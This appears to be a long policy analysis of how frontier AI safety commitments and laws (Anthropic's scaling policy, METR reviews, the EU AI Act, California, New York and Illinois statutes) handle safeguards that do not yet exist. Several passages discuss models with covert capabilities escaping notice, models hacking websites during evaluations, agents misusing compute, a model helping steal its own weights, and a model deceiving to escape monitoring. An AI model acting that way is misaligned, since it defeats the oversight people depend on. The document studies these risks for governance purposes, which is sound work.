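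In a simplified calculation, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the claim that the model lacks strong covert capabilities. For a catastrophe to occur, the model must be misaligned, it must attempt something catastrophic, and nobody must stop it. If each step has a 10 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall risk is 0.1 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, which would raise the chance of each step to 50 percent, the overall risk rises to about 0.7 percent. Most of that risk comes from the case in which the model has these capabilities, so more evidence about the separate steps would hardly reduce it unless that evidence also bore on covert capabilities.

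Anthropic acknowledged that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. Mowshowitz agreed that strong covert capabilities were probably absent for now but doubted that the company would notice misbehaviour. He pointed out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company noticed only when it looked back after OpenAI's troubles. That is good evidence against assuming that models are behaving well because no one has noticed misbehaviour, although failing to notice an accident in a test is different from missing a sustained plot.

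Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its rating of overall misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither rating corresponds to a stated probability, so readers can't tell how large the increase was or what rating would make the company stop.

Outside review of this part was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They couldn't check the report against the company's underlying records.

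### Whether Anthropic had crossed the research threshold

Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy, in February 2026, rated the risk from automated research very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields.

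By August, Anthropic had a more concrete test of whether models could replace its researchers. It collected technical problems its staff had already solved, removed those that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose, and measured how often each model found the root cause of the rest. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

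These scores support the conclusion that no model could yet replace the whole staff. They don't show how close Model 2 was, because diagnosing a problem that somebody has already identified is easier than deciding what to investigate. Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. METR had similar trouble with publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

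The doubling test produced a much closer result. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

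METR then published its own findings, based on extensive non-public data, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

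When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold of 2. The policy needs to specify what happens in that case. Anthropic's October 2024 version did so by requiring the company to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, which an estimate of 1.97 could not have done. The current version requires the company to discuss whether it believes it has crossed the threshold. That makes it easier to publish an honest estimate, but it also lets the company treat an estimate just below the threshold the same as one far below it.

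In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. In that autumn's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which described the new model's abilities and risks, the company judged that the risk from automated research was low and that the model was well below Anthropic's human researchers. Both statements could be true, since AI can speed up research a great deal without replacing the researchers. But someone who read only the system card would have missed what worried Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

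In early November, Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a few days later it declared in another filing that it had. Between the two filings, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and saw only the public version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accused Anthropic of gaslighting readers about automated research in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

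Outsiders can't resolve the dispute from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. This is a legitimate reason, but it means the public may have to rely on trusted reviewers for this threshold.

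In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could examine training as well as finished models. That should make it harder for a company to present its evidence selectively, but it won't settle how much evidence is enough. METR reported that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

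### An attempt to name the safeguards anyway

In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line under which no AI system could improve itself without explicit human approval and help, but they did not specify what meaningful approval would require. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, tries to fill in some of the details. It proposes two thresholds, each with two safeguards that developers should have in place before reaching it.

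A developer reaches the first threshold when AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering. This is the case if losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe. They should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.

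The second threshold concerns rapid improvement to catastrophic capabilities, such as weapons that could kill tens of millions of people. It applies if agents could reach such capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills and using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before agents reach this threshold, the developer should be promptly telling its government about any catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. It should also be able to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI itself from stealing its critical software.

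The proposal is useful because it separates work that can start immediately from work that depends on new research. A company can set up a channel to its government and reliably track its computing power without knowing how to prove that a model is aligned. Thorough understanding is much harder to specify. Clymer and colleagues want staff to understand the evidence themselves, and to let AI systems assess it only if there is a compelling reason to trust those systems. They give no test for when staff understand enough, and a company whose agents produce more code and experiments than people can read may be unable to comply without slowing down.

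The first threshold's layoff comparison is easy to grasp, but no company will run the experiment, so someone has to estimate the result. Clymer and colleagues offer no specific metric for the second threshold because they doubt that anyone can say in advance what evidence would predict rapid improvement. They call both thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action, so nothing in the proposal would require a developer to stop.

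They estimated that most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare, and their strongest advice to developers was to begin immediately. A company that began in 2025 would finish in 2027 or later, but METR already thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by July 2026.

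## Ways to write down a safeguard that does not exist yet

Clymer and colleagues advise developers to start immediately, which is easiest when a developer knows what to build. Often the person drafting a conditional rule has to describe a safeguard that nobody has built. The form of that description affects what the developer does in the meantime and what happens if the safeguard is late.

For example, a drafter has at least four ways to write the requirement that a model's weights must be safe from theft by a leading state.

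| Form | The example in that form | What the drafter has to know | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of controls | Keep the weights in a shielded building, on an isolated network, on chips that resist tampering | Which measures will work | Install the weakest version of each item |
| Performance standard | Hold a leading state's top-priority operation to at most a 10 percent chance of success | Which attackers matter and how to measure success | Choose easy tests, or narrow the group of attackers |
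| Argument standard | Convince a named judge that the risk of theft by a leading state is low | Who can judge competently and independently | Find a friendly judge, or select the evidence |
| Duty to define | Publish the required protection against leading states by 1 January 2027 | How early developers will need the definition | Define the protection it already has, or postpone the date |

Lists work for hazards that already exist. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that the highest US biosafety levels cover pathogens scientists can study, while its own higher safety levels were for systems nobody had built yet.

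### A crossing with nothing ready

Suppose the drafter writes the rule in January 2026, a model crosses the threshold in January 2028, and no available protection would reliably stop a leading state.

Under the list, the result depends on why the protection is inadequate. If nobody sells tamper-resistant chips yet, the developer can't comply and has to stop, even if it has found another way to protect the weights. If the developer can buy everything on the list but attackers have learned to get past it all, it complies and is allowed to continue, even though a state can steal the weights.

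The performance standard requires the developer to stop only if somebody can show that the developer does not meet it. To be 95 percent confident that an operation has at most a 10 percent chance of success, testers would need to see 29 independent attempts fail, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Each attempt would have to resemble a major intelligence operation, which no company can commission. The developer will probably measure something easier, such as whether hired testers can get in within a few weeks, and may well pass that test.

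The argument standard is more flexible. The developer could propose keeping the model in one sealed building and selling no access to it, and the judge could accept this without anyone amending the rule. If the developer has no good substitute, an honest judge has to refuse a company that has an expensive finished model and a long document explaining why the risk is acceptable. The company can then keep submitting new documents.

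The duty to define a safeguard doesn't by itself protect the weights. The developer complies by publishing a definition by January 2027, even if nobody can build what it describes. It has no further duty in January 2028 unless the drafter also required it to implement the definition or stop.

### From a list to outcomes at ASL-3

Anthropic has used all four forms. Its 2023 policy set a target for ASL-3 security: attackers without a state's resources should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be unable to steal them without significant expense. The policy then listed measures for reaching that target, including an inventory of all software, searches of the premises for intruders, controls that needed more than one person, and decoys to catch attackers.

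In October 2024, Anthropic replaced most of the list with required outcomes so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. The policy now required the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers and specified which groups this covered. To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to analyse the threats, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and document how the protection would hold on its partners' computers. Anthropic kept the list on its website as 17 planned controls, including fake model weights as bait, but called these plans non-binding.

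The redraft changed which attackers the standard covered as well as its form. The 2023 policy had promised to make theft expensive for state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, but the new standard excluded them. The new text was clearer about whom it covered, and "significant expense" was hard to measure. But a reader who saw the redraft as a change of method could have missed that Anthropic had also dropped a modest promise about states.

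People also have to agree on what an outcome means. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that much of the ASL-3 security work went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. He thought these limits were a reasonable bet but worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it more secure overall. He thought Anthropic would probably have complied without the limits under the less demanding reading of the standard, which left out sophisticated insiders.

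The 2024 policy also had a fairly strict default, which shows that a drafter can choose the default separately from the form. If Anthropic couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard immediately, it could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If it had no adequate stopgap, it would withdraw the model from users or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. These terms were stricter than the policy's summary, which mentioned only reducing the interim risk to acceptable levels.

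### A definition one level ahead

Anthropic promised to define each safety level, and the tests for it, one level ahead. The company wrote in its 2023 policy that safety measures drafted for every future level at once would "almost certainly not stand the test of time".

Yet the same policy sketched ASL-4 security, under which stealing the model should be prohibitively costly for states, even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. Anthropic expected this to require new research and several years of planning. If a company defines each level just before reaching the one below, its engineers can spend only as long building the safeguards as AI takes to advance by one level. If that takes 18 months and a safeguard takes 48 months to build, the definition comes 30 months too late.

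When Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025, it kept a weaker one to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. The engineers might therefore get no lead time.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without first publishing the ASL-4 tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered the warning tests. Anthropic had explained the change in a changelog but didn't mention it in the main version history on its website.

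Anthropic explained the change by saying that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. This is a fair objection to defining tests level by level, but a weaker reason for having no deadline, because the company could have set a separate date for each threshold.

### Who judges the argument

In 2026, Anthropic decided that lists of controls were too rigid for future levels and recommended arguments instead. The main difficulty then became deciding who should judge the arguments, rather than which controls to choose, since developers may disagree about what makes a good argument. Anthropic thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers have to make these arguments and which arguments are adequate, and countries would harmonise their standards of evidence. Until then, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments voluntarily.

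For now, Anthropic's executives normally decide. External reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements, but they can't reject its risk assessment. Mowshowitz describes the new approach as relying on "reasonable-to-us arguments", which is harsh but fair about who decides.

The method for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold had already shifted in the same way. A critic commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the 2024 version had replaced tests fixed in advance with the personal judgement of the company's leaders. The critic conceded that the 2023 version was not very firm either, because Anthropic could decide afterwards that a test had been too cautious.

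Anthropic answered that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Its experience supports this. The 2023 policy included five placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, and within a year the company had switched to tests it considered better. It then had to disclose that, on one reading, it should have amended the policy before switching.

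### Safety cases in older industries

British industries have used argument standards for decades. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators be required to make a safety case for every installation. Regulations introduced in 1992 required operators to have a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator.

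Existing platforms could keep running while their operators wrote safety cases. The operators had until November 1993 to submit them and until November 1995 to get them accepted. In 1989, before it required safety cases, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves so that gas from connected pipelines could not keep feeding a fire. It used a specific requirement where it already understood the danger and knew the remedy, and an argument standard for the rest.

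British safety law generally requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. By itself, this rule might allow a nuclear plant to keep running when it is still dangerous after its operator has done everything practicable. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), the Health and Safety Executive therefore also proposed upper limits on the yearly risk of death, of roughly 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A plant above these limits could not normally operate, whatever its benefits. An argument standard for AI needs a similar limit, because a developer that can't stop a leading state may truthfully argue that it has done everything practicable. The judge then has to ask whether the remaining risk is low enough.

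The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and the independent adviser endorsed the work anyway. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

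He proposed calling the document a "risk case", to encourage its writers to look for dangers instead of setting out to prove that the aircraft was safe. Karnofsky prefers Anthropic's Risk Reports for a similar reason: they don't start from the premise that the company has met a standard. But this approach weakens the default against proceeding. An oil company can't run a platform without an accepted safety case, whereas Anthropic can report high risk and still continue if the required people approve.

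Engineers in the older industries can also check an argument against decades of records on fires, leaks and broken parts. Nobody has comparable records of states trying to steal model weights, and a developer might not notice a successful theft.

### How much to settle in advance

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content is settled before people act, from standards, whose content a judge settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares their costs. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more to apply because each case needs a fresh judgement. If writing a detailed rule costs as much as judging 20 cases, the rule recovers that cost after 20 cases.

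Kaplow's calculation includes what it costs people to work out in advance what a standard will require of them. This cost is very large for a developer that has to order special chips years before a judge decides whether they are good enough. Without it, a list might never be worth writing, because only a few developers are likely to cross the highest capability thresholds and a drafter may have to rewrite the list for each new generation of technology.

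In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start mostly with broad principles for frontier AI and have regulators and outside parties closely oversee how developers comply. They think the requirements should probably become more specific over time. They warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, while principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. Their recommendation assumes, among other things, that many safety practices are still immature and that regulators are better able to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules.

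Schuett and colleagues accept that the right amount of detail varies between requirements. Their assumptions seem to fit alignment better than weight security. RAND and the SL5 task force have already described in detail how to protect weights, so a drafter could write a useful list of measures for that, but nobody could yet write one for proving that a model won't sabotage its developer.

Performance standards depend on someone checking the performance. New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 let builders choose their own methods as long as the finished building met requirements such as keeping out water. Thousands of new homes then leaked and rotted, and people were already living in them by the time the damage showed. Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) attributes much of the failure to weak accountability for results.

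One objection to performance and argument standards is that their vagueness only hides the readiness gap. A missing item on a list is easy to see, but a developer without adequate protection can still write an argument that its protection is adequate. The usual reply is that detail written too early commits developers to the wrong safeguard. Karnofsky adds that when staff find a requirement unreasonable, they may work hard to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose.

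Anthropic's experience suggests that both sides are partly right. The company never wrote a detailed list for ASL-4, but its leaders understood that the standard meant protection against states, which was enough for them to see that they were unlikely to be ready. However, naming the attacker gave engineers very little guidance on what to build, and the work lost its urgency.

British safety law has a device that could help with both problems. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, the regulator can approve a code of practice that explains in detail how to fulfil a general duty. An employer may use a different method, but if the regulator prosecutes, the employer has to show that this method fulfilled the duty.

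In the example, the binding requirement would name leading states as the attackers and set a limit on the risk. The code would list the building, the network and the chips. In January 2028, everyone could see that the chips were missing, and the developer could propose a substitute to an outside judge. If the judge refused it, the default would apply, so the drafter would still have to write a default. The regulator would also have to publish the code early enough. If the slowest item takes four years to build, a code published in January 2026 would be two years late.

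## Who fills in the safeguards under AI statutes

Legislators writing AI laws put the duty in the statute and leave its technical content to somebody else, as the British Parliament did in its law on safety at work. This arrangement is called delegation. When a safeguard doesn't exist yet, whoever writes the technical content can describe it strictly, loosely or not at all, and so has a large say in what happens during the readiness gap.

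The European Union gives the job of specifying safeguards to standards bodies and, for the most capable models, to a group of experts who wrote a code of practice. California, New York and Illinois give it to the developers.

### European standards bodies

Since 1985, EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, according to the European Ombudsman. A law can require manufacturers to protect workers from moving parts, for example, and a standard can then specify the guard. The EU's AI Act does the same for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of the Act's technical standards, explains that legislators deliberately kept these requirements abstract and relied on industry experts to make them more prescriptive.

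The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a recognised standards organisation to write a standard. A committee of experts drafts it, and if the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows this harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. A developer may ignore the standard, but must then show compliance another way.

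Standards organisations can also refuse the request or miss the deadline. The European Commission may then write "common specifications" itself under Article 41 of the Act, provided that no suitable standard has been published in the Official Journal or is likely to be within a reasonable period. A developer that doesn't follow these specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, found that the Commission had first presented this power as a narrow fallback but now seemed more inclined to use it.

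The fallback helps if experts know what a standard should contain but can't agree on it or finish it. It doesn't help if nobody, including the Commission's officials, knows how to show that a model won't sabotage its developer.

The standards bodies have so far concentrated on high-risk systems, whose rules the EU postponed in July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendments did not postpone the separate duties for general-purpose models, which already applied. Those duties cover the models most likely to reach the capability thresholds in company frameworks.

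### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of such models to test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate".

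Until a harmonised standard covers these duties, a developer can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. The code offers weaker protection than a harmonised standard because it does not create a presumption of conformity. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. The Commission can also give a code general validity throughout the EU. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission and the member states have confirmed that the 2025 code is an adequate voluntary tool.

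Independent experts drafted the code, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Developers that sign the code must write a framework with measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities, and the framework must outline the safeguards each tier would require. This partly restores the promise Anthropic dropped in 2025 to define its requirements one level ahead, though an outline may not be detailed enough for engineers to build from.

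By default, the chapter also allows a developer to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, the developer must first take measures to make them acceptable, which can include withholding the model from the market or withdrawing it. Taken literally, this is an implicit pause on development as well as release.

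For security, each developer sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will be able to do later. The chapter doesn't name the most capable states among the attackers the goal must cover. A developer approaching automated AI research would find it hard to argue that it expected no interest from those states, but it could still dispute which of their operations it has to withstand.

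The legislators delegated to the experts, who left several of the hardest decisions to the developers. Each developer defines its own tiers, security goal and criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it changes its framework, it must record how and why, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days.

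### Three states that let developers write the framework

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois later adopted this requirement almost word for word. All three laws define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

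The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the measures it applies when a model reaches them, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models internally. None of the three laws sets a threshold, specifies a level of security or requires a halt. A developer could satisfy this part of the law while committing to very little, as long as its framework covers the ten subjects.

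| Law | When the framework duty applies | Maximum penalty for departing from the framework | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Every year, from 2028 |

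All three therefore penalize a developer that breaks its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest developer the rule covers, which takes in about $1.4 million a day on annual revenue of $500 million.

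The laws let a developer change its framework without advance notice or an official's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the laws set no test for whether the justification is good enough. On a plain reading, a developer could loosen a requirement, act on the change the next day and tell the public four weeks later.

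Of the three laws, Illinois's does the most to check what developers write about themselves. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and the governor signed it in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly audit as its main advance on the other two. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted documents, and reports any material departure from the law's requirements, including the developer's duty to follow its framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

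The auditors may not be ready either. An earlier version of SB 53 also required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law doesn't require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. The audits Illinois requires still have to be developed, and the law allows about 18 months for that.

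### The bars on release that legislators gave up

Two earlier texts went further. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, much as SB 53 does now. It would also have barred developers, whatever their protocols said, from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a violator to stop.

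Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as its stricter predecessor.

New York made a similar change within a single law. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 barred deployment of a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The amended version she signed in March 2026 has no such bar. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

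A bar of this kind is a performance standard with a default. It specifies what the developer must do when no safeguard is good enough, even though the legislature has not described the safeguard. Its weakness is the word "unreasonable", which a court would have to interpret for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, probably while the developer argued that every competitor was taking the same risk.

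### One missing safeguard under each law

In March 2028, when the framework duties of all three states apply, an imaginary developer has a framework that requires SL4 security before anyone inside or outside the company uses a model above the framework's AI research automation threshold. On 1 March, the company accepts that its new model has crossed the threshold. Its security is at SL3, and its engineers need another 12 months to reach SL4. The company wants to use the model for AI research immediately and release it in May.

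| Law | What the developer must do | Whether it may amend first | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if it signed the code | Hold back until it can determine that the risk is acceptable, and keep security adequate | Yes, but the duties in the Act remain | The Commission can restrict sales in the EU |
| EU AI Act, if it did not sign | Show by other means that its protection is adequate | Yes, but the duties in the Act remain | The Commission can restrict sales in the EU |
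| California | Follow its own framework | Yes, with publication within 30 days | Nobody under SB 53 |
| New York | Follow its own framework | Yes, with publication within 30 days | Nobody under the RAISE Act, if its registration is in order |
| Illinois | Follow its own framework | Yes, with publication within 30 days | Nobody under SB 315, if its registration is in order |
| SB 1047, had it become law | Hold back if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes, but the bar remains | A court, if the attorney general asks |

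In the three states, the developer has a legal reason to wait the full 12 months only if it doesn't change its framework. If it keeps the framework unchanged and uses the model sooner, it breaks all three laws and faces a penalty of up to $1 million in each state for a first violation. The laws don't specify whether each day or each use is a separate violation, so the total could be higher.

The company can avoid this by amending its framework before it acts. On 2 March it replaces SL4 with SL3, on 3 March its researchers start using the model, and by 1 April it publishes the new text with a justification. Announcing the waiver is awkward, but the company can truthfully explain that SL4 would take another year and that its competitors aren't waiting. If its framework already contained an escape clause about competitors, it might not have to amend it.

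The laws do make it harder to hide what happened. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The company couldn't safely claim to have SL4 security, or deny that it had crossed a threshold when its own staff had established that it had. The California and Illinois laws, but not New York's amended act, also forbid the company to retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report violations to the attorney general. This protection may matter more than the fines, because few outsiders could find out what level of security the company had reached.

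State officials might learn of the crossing before the public does. Developers normally send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, and the public can't obtain it under freedom of information laws. But if a foreign intelligence service then copied the weights, the developer might not have to report the theft, because all three laws count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. A developer would have to report a model that deceived it to escape monitoring even if no one was hurt, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reporting rules are thus better suited to failures of alignment than to failures of security, the two safeguards most likely to be missing.

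New York and Illinois do have one flat prohibition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York can therefore forbid a company to operate a model because the company hasn't registered, but not because a foreign state could steal the weights. The office that administers the law can issue further rules, though the examples in its mandate concern reporting and publication.

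The three statutes leave existing rights and remedies in place, so an attorney general might still find grounds in some other law. California's legislators decided not to write a halt into SB 53. They wrote that they intended to create more transparency, so it would be unfair to treat the omission as a drafting error.

The EU has stronger powers over the planned release in May. The duty to provide adequate cybersecurity comes from the Act, so the developer can't remove it by rewriting its framework. The Commission could evaluate the model, require further safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. It could also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it would first have to show that SL3 was inadequate for this model, without a harmonised standard to cite.

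The European Commission's power over the internal research is much less certain. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that an exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer could argue that a model doing AI research is being used for research. The Commission could answer that the exclusion protects work on an unfinished model, and that this one is finished and in use. A signatory of the code has also promised not to proceed with development or use, but it can leave the code, and the Commission would find it hard to inspect a server in another country.

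SB 1047 would have applied most directly to the internal research, because using a model to build other models is different from training or evaluating that model. Even if the model had crossed a research threshold, the attorney general would still have had to link weak security to an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

### Expertise and speed against self-set duties

The first argument for delegation is that legislators know too little to write the safeguards themselves. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued around the time of the SB 1047 veto that governments should make companies keep their commitments but should not yet write those commitments, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them, or how to reduce the danger. It still wanted the legal structure in place early, since a legislature that started only when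 a model crossed a threshold might need another 24 months.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gives much the same account of why Anthropic supported all three state laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take. A detailed statute might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in rules that left the content to companies like itself, but the problem he describes was real, and Anthropic's own detailed plans from 2023 did not last long.

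The other advantage of leaving safeguards to developers is speed. Illinois legislators settled their text in May 2026, and developers do not need a framework under it until January 2028. In the first seven months of 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and then amended it several times. Williams and Freund welcome this kind of revision because they doubt that current frameworks will stay fit for purpose, and they warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. If a statute had fixed the 2023 definition of ASL-3, it would have kept the definition's mistakes as well as its promises.

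But a developer can weaken its framework just as quickly. And if the law punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks, precise promises become a legal liability. If one developer promises SL4, another promises "appropriate security", and both reach only SL3, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although their weights are equally easy to steal. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to make its promise vaguer.

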